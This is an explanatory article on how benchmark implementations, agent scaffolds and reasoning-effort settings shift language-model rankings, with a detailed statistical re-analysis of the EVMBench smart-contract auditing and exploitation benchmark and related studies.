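# How benchmark, scaffold and reasoning-effort settings change AI model rankings

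## What a model ranking measures and what can move it

A model ranking orders language models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish rankings when they release a model, and companies consult them when choosing one. Before running a benchmark, evaluators choose the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, the amount of reasoning to allow and the method for reading off an answer. These choices change the scores, but whether they also change the order depends on the benchmark, the models and the choice in question.

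### Three versions of one test

In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The company behind the leaderboard investigated, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the code. Three implementations of MMLU were in circulation: the original from the test's makers at UC Berkeley, one inside HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford, and one inside the Evaluation Harness, a testing library from the non-profit EleutherAI. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's version. Meta had adapted Berkeley's. Hugging Face then put eight models through all three, with these results in per cent correct:

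| Model | HELM | EleutherAI | Berkeley original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama 7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

The prompts barely differed. EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject, and two of the three put "Question:" before the question. The larger difference was in what counted as the model's answer. Berkeley's code chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model had given the highest probability. HELM's code used the model's most likely next word, so if any other word was more likely than all four letters, the model got no point for that question, even where Berkeley's code would have given it one. EleutherAI's code compared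 the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together.

LLaMA 65B scored 15 percentage points lower on EleutherAI's version than on the other two. Falcon 40B lost only 3 or 4 points, so it took first place. Three models that had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the other two versions gained 6 to 10 points on EleutherAI's. Falcon 7B rose from last of the eight models on Berkeley's code to fifth on EleutherAI's.

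None of the three versions is obviously the right one. Hugging Face points out that restricting the comparison to four letters gives the model a hint about what an answer looks like, which may raise weaker models' scores. Contributors to EleutherAI's library eventually rewrote its version to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

That resolved the discrepancy, but small changes to a benchmark can still alter a ranking. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) varied small details of MMLU across eleven models and more than twenty settings. Models moved by as many as eight places. In one experiment, they shuffled the answer choices in three subjects, after checking by hand that no answer depended on its position. Five of the eleven models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth.

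Those three subjects have only about 100 questions each, so chance probably accounts for some of the reshuffling. It is a less likely explanation for the results on the full 14,042 questions. When Alzahrani and colleagues put every correct answer at A, Llama 2 7B went from last place, with 41.8%, to first, with 66.4%. When they put every correct answer at D, it scored 23.4%. This arrangement is artificial, but it isolates a preference for certain letters or positions that also affects scores on the ordinary version, though more weakly. Yi-6B also fell several places under other alterations, and the researchers suspected that it had overfitted to the benchmark's usual format. A related concern is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. The developers had not published that data, so the suspicion remained unconfirmed.

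Many changes barely affected the ranking, such as removing the subject from the instructions or replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:".

### Where the settings enter

Testing has since shifted from single questions towards agents, systems in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. Testing agents requires far more software than MMLU did. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop for acting. Many engineers call it a "harness" or "agent framework" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, but acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for rankings because a change in either layer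 can change a score.

Reasoning effort is a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. The levels have names such as low, medium and high, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the available levels and the default depend on the model. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, lists the default as medium for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, high for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and max for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An evaluator who keeps the defaults therefore compares these three models at three different levels. Choosing the same level for all of them only partly fixes this, because the names don't refer to a common quantity. For Google's recent Gemini models, Inspect translates high, xhigh and max into the same top level, while for OpenAI's recent models they are three separate levels.

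A configuration is one model with one scaffold at one effort setting. A rollout, which some sources call a trial, is one attempt by a configuration at one task. In one example task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent must fix a login system that users can bypass by leaving the password field empty.

The benchmark supplies a description of the flaw, the code to repair, and the tests that determine the score. The scaffold turns the description into a prompt, adds standing instructions and a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests), and sends all of this to the model. The model reasons, typically for longer at a higher effort setting, and outputs a request to read a file. The model can't open the file itself, so the scaffold opens it and appends the contents to the conversation, either in full or cut to, say, the first few hundred lines. The model reasons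 again, requests an edit and then a test run, and receives an error.

Much now depends on the scaffold's rules, which determine how much of the error message the model receives, how many more turns it gets, and which older material is dropped once the conversation outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The run ends when the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches its limit. The benchmark's tests then run on the repaired code, checking that the login rejects both an empty password and a missing one. The rollout scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A second rollout of the same configuration may well go differently, because the model's output varies from run to run.

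The settings can also interfere with each other. OpenAI notes that reasoning takes up room in the context window and counts towards the cap on output, so a model can use up its allowance before it produces any visible answer. If a scaffold sets a tight cap, a higher effort setting could therefore lower the score, especially for the models that reason at greatest length. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found similar problems when it tested models through different hosting companies. Some hosts capped output below the roughly 32,000 tokens (word fragments) that one open model needed for a test of science questions. At one host the effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels gave the same performance.

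### Main effects and interactions

Suppose that model A scores 60 and model B scores 50 with scaffold 1, and that scaffold 2 adds 10 points to every model's score. A then scores 70 and B scores 60, so A still leads by 10. A change that is the same for every model is called a main effect. It can make this year's scores incomparable with last year's, but it can't change the ranking.

Now suppose that the second scaffold suits B much better:

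| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 65 |

The switch adds 10 points to A and 30 to B. The average gain, 20 points, is the main effect. A gains 10 points less than that and B gains 10 more, and this variation between models is called an interaction. Here it puts B ahead of A. If B had risen only to 65, there would still have been an interaction, but A would have kept a 5-point lead, down from 10. Two models swap places only when the difference between their gains is larger than the original gap between their scores, so a swap is more likely when the scores are close.

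The averages in the last column are equal, so neither model is better overall in this example. The difference between them under either scaffold comes entirely from the interaction between model and scaffold.

Real results mix main effects and interactions. A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold's strategy, from plain tool-calling to ReAct, in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 73.3% to 53.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66.7% to 46.7%, a main effect of 20 points on both. GPT-4o fell by 26.7 points, from a tie with Haiku to last place. The interaction can also depend on the tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) ran 66 configurations on three benchmarks and found that the best scaffold for the Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed with the benchmark, while a single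 scaffold suited Kimi best on all three.

The small experiment had only 15 tasks, so each task is worth one fifteenth of the score, and GPT-4o's extra fall amounts to one task.

### How much is chance

The usual way to reason about this treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that could have been in it. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, and for tasks scored pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

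SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, this is √(0.25 / 50), or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the score is 50% give or take 14. Precision is expensive: halving the error takes four times as many tasks. With 15 tasks, the standard error at 50% is about 13 points. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent of one another. Where a benchmark has several questions about one passage of text, Miller finds that the true standard error can be three times what the simple formula gives.

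One way to compare two models is to combine their standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Two models near 50% on 50 tasks would then need a gap of almost 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. This method discards useful information when both models did the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. A 10-point gap between two students means more if they sat the same exam than if they sat exams from different years, because one year's exam may have been easier.

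A paired test makes use of this by comparing two systems task by task. Say that A passes 60 of 100 tasks and B passes 50. Treated separately, the two scores give a standard error for the difference of 7 points, and a lead of 10 is unremarkable. Now look at the individual tasks. Perhaps both models passed 48 of them and both failed 38, A alone passed 12, and B alone passed 2. On 86 tasks the models don't differ at all. The evidence is in the other 14, and those split 12 to 2. The standard error of the paired difference comes to 3.6 points, and the lead of 10 is nearly three times that. (McNemar's test, a standard method for pass-or-fail results, works from exactly these disagreements.)

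Pairing reduces the error only if the two models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If A had passed 30 tasks that B failed, and B had passed 20 that A failed, the totals would still be 60 and 50, but the paired error would be 7 points, the same as the unpaired error. In practice, models do tend to fail the same tasks. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest detectable difference between two typical models near 50% is 11 points when the scores are treated separately and 8 when they are paired. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

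A model's score depends partly on luck, both in which tasks the benchmark happens to include and in how the model happens to do on a given attempt. More attempts per task average out only the second kind of luck. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%. Two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

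None of these error bars includes the variation caused by settings. A standard error describes how much a score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with new tasks and kept everything else the same. For MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, it is about 0.4 points, but the choice of implementation changed LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points. Reliability is a broader measure. It is the share of the observed differences between models that would persist if someone repeated the evaluation under other acceptable conditions, such as a different scaffold. Researchers estimate it by dividing the total variation in scores into the parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations.

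### Measuring agreement between two orders

Kendall's tau measures how much a change of settings alters a ranking. It is the number of model pairs in the same order before and after the change, minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

For example, HELM ranks the top four models from the MMLU affair in the order LLaMA 65B, LLaMA 30B, Falcon 40B, LLaMA 13B. EleutherAI ranks them Falcon 40B, LLaMA 65B, LLaMA 30B, LLaMA 13B. Falcon moves ahead of two models, so two of the six pairs reverse and four keep their order. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

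The same calculation on all eight models gives a tau of 0.79, with only 3 of the 28 pairs reversed, even though a different model ranks first in each version. Tau counts every pair equally, so in a long table, a stable middle can hide a change at the top. It also ignores the size of the gaps, so a swap between two models 0.2 points apart counts as much as one between models 20 points apart. A single model that moves many places can also lower tau. When Alzahrani and colleagues placed every correct answer at A, tau against the standard order fell to 0.455, with 15 of 55 pairs reversed, and 10 of those reversals came from Llama 2 7B moving above all ten other models.

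### Which model, or which system

People use rankings to judge which model is better, or which complete system of model and scaffold is better. In the two-by-two example above, the models tie, and the best system is B with scaffold 2, at 80. An evaluator who had tried only scaffold 1 would have put A first. That ranking would be correct for the two systems tested, but it wouldn't justify concluding that A is the better model.

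Agent leaderboards tend not to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of a software-repair leaderboard, estimates that scaffolds and models have effects of the same order of magnitude on that leaderboard. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing each model with several scaffolds when the study is about the model, and treats the scaffold as part of what is being tested when the study is about the deployed system.

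The obvious way to compare models is to give them all the same scaffold. Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold usually good enough for this, and uses leading products such as Claude Code when it wants to find out how far the technology has advanced. A shared scaffold can still be unfair to some models, as scaffold 1 was to B. Evaluators can instead try to bring out what each model can do through prompts, tools, scaffold and compute, which is called elicitation. But the ranking then partly reflects how hard they worked on each model, and tuning a scaffold on the test itself inflates the score.

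The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that draws on the work of government bodies in ten member jurisdictions, recommends scoring every model the same way in all cases. It says that how far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on what the evaluators are trying to learn. Settings should stay constant when testing whether one prompt suits a particular model, but a test of what a model can do may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

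## EVMBench: smart-contract rankings under new scaffolds, effort levels and data

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It holds money and pays it out according to its code, so a flaw in the code can let an attacker take the money, usually permanently. Projects have their contracts audited before launch, and some run public contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws. Smart contracts are convenient for testing AI agents because the same starting state and transactions always give the same result. A test can let an agent attack a private copy of a blockchain and then check whether the money moved.

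In February 2026 OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMBench, named after the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs contracts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes. In Detect, an agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report, which is scored by the share of known vulnerabilities it identifies. In Patch, the agent must repair the code without breaking it, and in Exploit, it must drain funds from contracts on an isolated local blockchain. At launch the benchmark had 120 vulnerabilities from 40 code repositories, mostly from contests on the auditing platform Code4rena. Detect uses all 120. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that Patch uses 45 and Exploit uses 24.

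The modes had different leaders from the start. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 led Detect with 45.6%, while GPT-5.3-Codex led Exploit with 72% and Patch with 41.5%. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that the best models exploited less than 20% of the critical flaws when work on the benchmark began, and predicts that agents will do a growing share of audits.

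These results came from 14 configurations of eight models. Almost every model ran in its own developer's scaffold, with Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex CLI. Only GPT-5.2 also ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. A gap between a Claude model and a GPT model could therefore have come from the model, the scaffold or both.

### The re-evaluation

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the benchmark within weeks of its release. They kept the same tasks and grading but tested more configurations, 26 on Detect and 15 on Exploit. They added newer models, ran three models in both OpenCode and their developers' own scaffolds, and varied the reasoning effort of two GPT models. They also collected 22 later attacks on real contracts. Zhou co-founded BlockSec, a blockchain security company.

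Most configurations had only one run, and Peng and colleagues give no confidence intervals. On Detect, one vulnerability is worth 0.8 percentage points, so a 5-point gap is six vulnerabilities. The standard error of a score near 30% is about 4 points. In an unpaired comparison, two such scores would need to differ by about 12 points, or 14 vulnerabilities, before chance became an unlikely explanation. A paired test would lower that threshold, but vulnerabilities from the same repository aren't independent, which raises it.

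Opus 4.6 again ranked first of 26 configurations on Detect, with 47.5%. Its lead is fairly secure, at 10 points over the runner-up and at least 12.5 over those in fourth place and below. The order further down means much less, because the 19 configurations from 6th to 24th place are all within nine vulnerabilities of each other.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Fifteen configurations ran in both modes. The table gives their scores, with partial credit on Exploit for draining part of the funds.

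| Configuration | Detect (of 120) | Exploit (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 14.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 14.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 11.93 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 30 | 11.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 11.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 33 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 9.94 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 29 | 9.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 7.67 |
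| GPT-5.2, extra high | 34 | 7.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 34 | 5.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 45 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 31 | 4.00 |

Sonnet 4.6 leads Exploit by only two thirds of one vulnerability, so it and Opus 4.6 are effectively tied. Peng and colleagues don't report a Kendall's tau for the two rankings. A separate calculation from their scores gives −0.17, with 42 pairs of configurations keeping their order, 60 reversing and 3 tied in one mode or the other. Two unrelated rankings of fifteen items would typically have a tau within about 0.2 of zero, so −0.17 is no evidence that models good at detecting vulnerabilities are bad at exploiting them. Eight of the fifteen configurations are also two GPT models at four effort levels each. Averaging each model's scores across effort levels, and keeping only the plain version of Gemini 3.1 Pro,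 leaves eight models and a tau of 0.04.

Either way, the Detect ranking barely predicts the Exploit ranking. The researchers take this to mean that the two tasks need different abilities. They could be right, but noise also pushes tau towards zero. With 24 vulnerabilities, the standard error of an Exploit score near 50% is about 10 points, so the two rankings would differ somewhat even if the same ability decided both tasks.

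*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, shows more agreement between detection and exploitation rankings. It tested ten configurations on 541 past attacks for detection and 200 for exploitation. Tau between the two rankings, again calculated from the published scores, is 0.64. The ten configurations differ more in overall ability, with detection scores from 4.6% to 37.5%, so their ranking is more likely to hold across tasks. The exploitation task also provides the type and location of the flaw, so it tests a narrower skill than EVMBench's Exploit mode.

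Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception in both studies, ranking much higher on detection than on exploitation. On Huang and colleagues' detection task it came second, 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5, but on exploitation it came seventh, with 20.2% against GPT-5.5's 43.7%. In the re-evaluation, the version with custom tools came second on Detect and 14th of 15 on Exploit. Because this drop appears in two studies with different tasks and scaffolds, it is the best-supported change of rank between task types. Without Gemini, tau on CyberChainBench rises to 0.83.

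Peng and colleagues left out Patch because, in the original experiments, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws once it knew which mechanism was broken. They concluded that patching was mostly a matter of finding the flaw. On CyberChainBench, agents received the flaw's location and type and the record of the attack, but no configuration repaired more than a quarter of the contracts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 1.1%. A Patch ranking might therefore have differed from the Detect ranking too.

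The change of leader on Exploit is hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.6 overtook GPT-5.3-Codex partly because GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 41% to 50%, depending on effort, compared with 72.2% at launch, even though the model, tasks and product were the same. GPT-5.2 also did worse, scoring at most 37.5% compared with the 62.5% that Peng and colleagues quote from the original study. On Detect, Peng and colleagues got at most 28% from GPT-5.2, while a later comparison, Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), gives 38%. Opus 4.6, however, scored about as well on Detect as it had at launch.

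One possible cause is that all calls in the re-evaluation went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The researchers say they can't rule out that it sometimes served something different from the official version of a model. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it affected the GPT models more than the Claude models, it could have changed the leader without any change in the models' abilities.

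### The contamination argument

About 36 of EVMBench's 40 repositories come from contests that ended before August 2025. According to the auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026), the training data ends in May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and in August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The benchmark blocks agents' internet access, but a model trained on a contest's published findings may still be able to reproduce them. Its score would then overstate how well it can audit new code.

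Possible contamination is a good reason to distrust the level of the scores but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking, because it changes the ranking only if some models saw more of the answers than others or remembered them better. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any model memorised the answers.

Their Incidents dataset, which was meant to remove the problem, contains 22 attacks from after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any tested model's training data. Each attack exploited a single serious flaw and caused a confirmed financial loss. Peng and colleagues report that GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 25th to 7th, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from 2nd to last.

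But GLM-5 was 25th out of 26 and then 7th out of 8. Ranking only the eight configurations that took both tests gives a fairer comparison:

| Configuration | EVMBench Detect | Rank | Incidents | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 1 | 65.0% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 2 | 30.0% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 3 | 55.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 27.5% | 4 | 54.5% | 4 |
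| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 25.0% | 5 | 50.0% | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 6 | 59.1% | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 7 | 45.5% | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 8 | 42.9% | 7 |

GLM-5 moved up one place, from last to second-last, and only because Gemini dropped below it. Tau between the two orders is 0.36. Without Gemini it is 0.71, and the only reversals left come from GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort, which passed Sonnet 4.6 and two of its own other effort levels. (These are also calculations from the published scores, not results from the paper.)

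The paper's description of its set-up doesn't match its results, so it is unclear which configurations ran. The set-up lists Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the plain version of Gemini 3.1 Pro for this test, but the results omit all four and instead include three more effort levels of GPT-5.3-Codex and the Gemini version with custom tools. The table above follows the results and assumes that GPT-5.3-Codex ran in Codex CLI, as listed in the set-up.

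Some runs are also missing, so Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini have grades for only 20 of the 22 incidents, and GLM-5 for 21. If Opus 4.6 had failed both of its missing incidents, it would have tied for first with GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort. Gemini would have stayed last even with two more successes.

Gemini's fall is also too large to put down to chance easily. Its score dropped by 7.5 points while the other seven rose by an average of 25, a difference of about 33 points. The standard error of Gemini's own change is about 11. (Picking out the most extreme of eight results makes it look somewhat more certain than it is.)

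### What else changed with the data

Seven of the eight models scored higher on the new incidents than on EVMBench. If the models had relied mainly on memorisation for their EVMBench scores, their scores should have fallen. The increase doesn't rule out memorisation, though, because the new test was probably easier for other reasons.

Each incident has exactly one flaw, whereas an EVMBench repository has three on average. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop after finding one issue, which lowers their score on EVMBench but not on Incidents. The incidents also involve live contracts rather than contest submissions, and flaws that attackers had already exploited, whereas some of the contest flaws may never have been exploited. Any of these differences, or the age of the data, could explain Gemini's fall.

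CyberChainBench allows a cleaner comparison, because its older and newer cases have the same format. Huang and colleagues split off the 86 attacks from 2025 or later and found that detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower on them, while exploitation and patching scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. They suggest that reading about an old attack helps a model more with naming the flaw than with writing working code.

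On the new cases, Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 39.1% to 26.7%, so Gemini stayed ahead. The new cases appear to have lowered both models' scores much more than they changed the gap between them. This is evidence against memorisation as the explanation for Gemini's last place on Incidents.

The split isn't perfect. Huang and colleagues say that all 86 cases are more recent than the training data of every model they tested, but those models included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose training data, according to OpenZeppelin, runs well into 2025. The newer attacks may also have been harder to recognise.

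### No successful exploits in 110 attempts

Peng and colleagues also asked five agents to exploit the 22 incidents, and all 110 attempts failed. Because every agent scored zero, the result can't be used to rank them, but it became the study's best-known finding. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) reported it as evidence that EVMBench may have been too optimistic about automation.

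The dispute is over which step holds agents back. EVMBench concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck, partly because hints helped so much. GPT-5.2's Exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when the model was told the mechanism, and to 95.8% when it was also told how the attempt would be graded. Peng and colleagues replied that on real incidents agents found many flaws but exploited none.

However, the incidents were tested under different conditions from EVMBench, which runs on a clean local blockchain. Agents worked on a copy of the real blockchain from just before the attack, with no hints and a six-hour limit. An incident counted as solved only if the agent made a net profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan.

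Xiao, Killian and colleagues had already found that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could exploit some contracts attacked after their training data ended, so the zero in the re-evaluation was not a general limit on AI even then. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in a simulated test, which used only contracts from reports later than the model's training data. The model had eight tries at each contract and needed only one to work, which is more generous than a single run. Mythos Preview was also a stronger model than any of the five in the re-evaluation.

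### OpenCode against the developers' scaffolds

The re-evaluation includes six comparisons, all on Detect, in which only the scaffold changed and the model and effort setting stayed the same.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 33 | 35 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 29 | +2.5 |
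| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 33 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 30 | 28 | −1.7 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, and its scores were 2.5 points higher on average across all six. Peng and colleagues point out that a 5-point difference can move a configuration several places. In their table, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort is tied for 21st in Codex CLI and for 11th in OpenCode, mostly because so many configurations in the middle of the table have similar scores.

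The other models might have gained just as much from OpenCode, though. In these six comparisons, no model overtakes a different model when both move to OpenCode. Opus 4.5 stays first, and Sonnet 4.5 ties low-effort GPT-5.3-Codex after trailing it by one vulnerability. The only reversals are between effort levels of GPT-5.3-Codex. So the data support a modest average effect of the scaffold on scores, and they give a reason not to compare models run in different scaffolds. They don't show that changing the scaffold for every model would change which one is best.

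Even OpenCode's overall advantage is uncertain. If the scaffolds were equally good, OpenCode would still win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time, and the six are not independent because four involve the same model. Timeouts may also have affected the results. Sonnet 4.5 completed all 40 tasks in OpenCode but only 38 in Claude Code. Two tasks together contain six vulnerabilities on average, so the lost runs alone could explain why it found three fewer in Claude Code. Opus 4.5, however, found six more vulnerabilities in OpenCode despite completing only 35 tasks there, compared with 38 in Claude Code.

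A later study, *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), gives some idea of how much scores change between repeat runs. It tested newer models on EVMBench's Detect mode with and without a library of 83 "skills", which are files of auditing instructions that an agent can choose to open. Three configurations never opened one, so their two runs were close to repeats, apart from the list of skill names in the prompt. Their scores changed by two or three vulnerabilities. By that standard, the two OpenCode gaps of six vulnerabilities are probably not just chance, but the other four gaps could easily be.

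Three repeats of GPT-5.5 without skills had even steadier vulnerability counts, at 79, 79 and 78. But the two runs that found 79 can't have found the same ones, because their findings were worth 49.7% and 64.3% of the total prize money from the original audits. With skills, three runs found 97, 95 and 100.

The same study ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three scaffolds without skills. The model found 32 vulnerabilities with Claude Code, 34 with Codex and 34 with OpenCode. The study concludes that the model matters far more than the scaffold, but tests of one fairly weak model are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The results do, however, show no sign of a general OpenCode advantage.

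The skills themselves, which count as part of the scaffold, had very uneven effects:

| Configuration | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 79 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity | 47 | 50 |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 36 | 41 |

GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while Opus 4.8 never opened them. This clear interaction between model and skills nearly doubled GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8, from 17 vulnerabilities to 33. Their order didn't change because GPT-5.5 was already first.

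Specialised scaffolds may have larger effects than general ones. Nethermind reported that its own auditing product, AuditAgent, found 67% of EVMBench's vulnerabilities, against 47% for Opus 4.6. Its summary doesn't name the model AuditAgent uses, so the 20-point gap may reflect the model as well as the scaffold. GPT-5.5 later reached 65.8% with the ordinary Codex scaffold.

### Two models, two directions

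The re-evaluation tested two GPT models at four effort levels. The first four rows below give the number of vulnerabilities found on Detect, out of 120, and the last two give Exploit scores out of 24.

| | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Detect | 29 | 31 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Detect | 33 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode, Detect | 35 | 29 | 33 | 28 |
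| GPT-5.3-Codex as several agents, Detect | 28 | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2, Exploit | 9.00 | 4.00 | 5.67 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Exploit | 10.00 | 11.93 | 9.94 | 11.00 |

On Detect in Codex CLI, the ranking of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the effort level. GPT-5.2 improved from 24.2% at low effort to 28.3% at high and extra high, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best at low, with 27.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex led by four vulnerabilities at low effort, and GPT-5.2 led by five, seven and four at the other levels.

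All of these gaps are small, however, and GPT-5.3-Codex's pattern only partly repeats in the other tests, whereas a stable effect of effort should put the same levels on top each time. Its best level was low again in OpenCode, but extra high when it could divide the work among several agents. On the 22 incidents, its best level was high, with 13 found, against 12 at low, 11 at extra high and 10 at medium.

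On Exploit, GPT-5.2 scored 8 points higher at low effort than at extra high, a difference of two vulnerabilities. Peng and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance falls as computation rises, and suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks. However, the scores dropped sharply from low to medium effort and then climbed again, rather than falling steadily. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2 on Exploit at all four effort levels, though its lead ranged from one vulnerability to almost eight.

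### The judge and the answer key

EVMBench uses a program to grade Exploit by checking balances. For Detect, it uses GPT-5 to judge whether a written report describes a known flaw. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5 in this role, along with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex as alternative judges. They had GPT-5 rewrite the correct findings in three ways: with small errors that left the flaw recognisable, with large errors that made the finding wrong, and with large errors plus a claim that the finding was correct.

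All three judges accepted all 120 of the slightly altered findings. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 3 of the 120 badly altered ones and 4 of the 120 with the false claim. The two newer models each wrongly accepted one badly altered finding and one with the false claim. The researchers think the test caused one shared mistake, because the altered finding resembled the real flaw too closely.

This suggests the judge is basically competent, since errors this rare would barely affect a score. But the test used tidy rewrites of known findings, while agents' reports can be vaguer and differ in style from model to model. Regrading the agents' actual reports with the alternative judges would have tested the ranking more directly.

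Errors in the answer key may be a bigger problem. OpenZeppelin reviewed some of EVMBench's newer audits and judged that at least four of the listed high-severity vulnerabilities don't exist, because the described attacks fail. An agent that correctly ignores all four scores 3.3 points lower than one that reports them. That difference is enough to change many ranks in the middle of the Detect table, where scores are close, but too small to explain Opus 4.6's lead.

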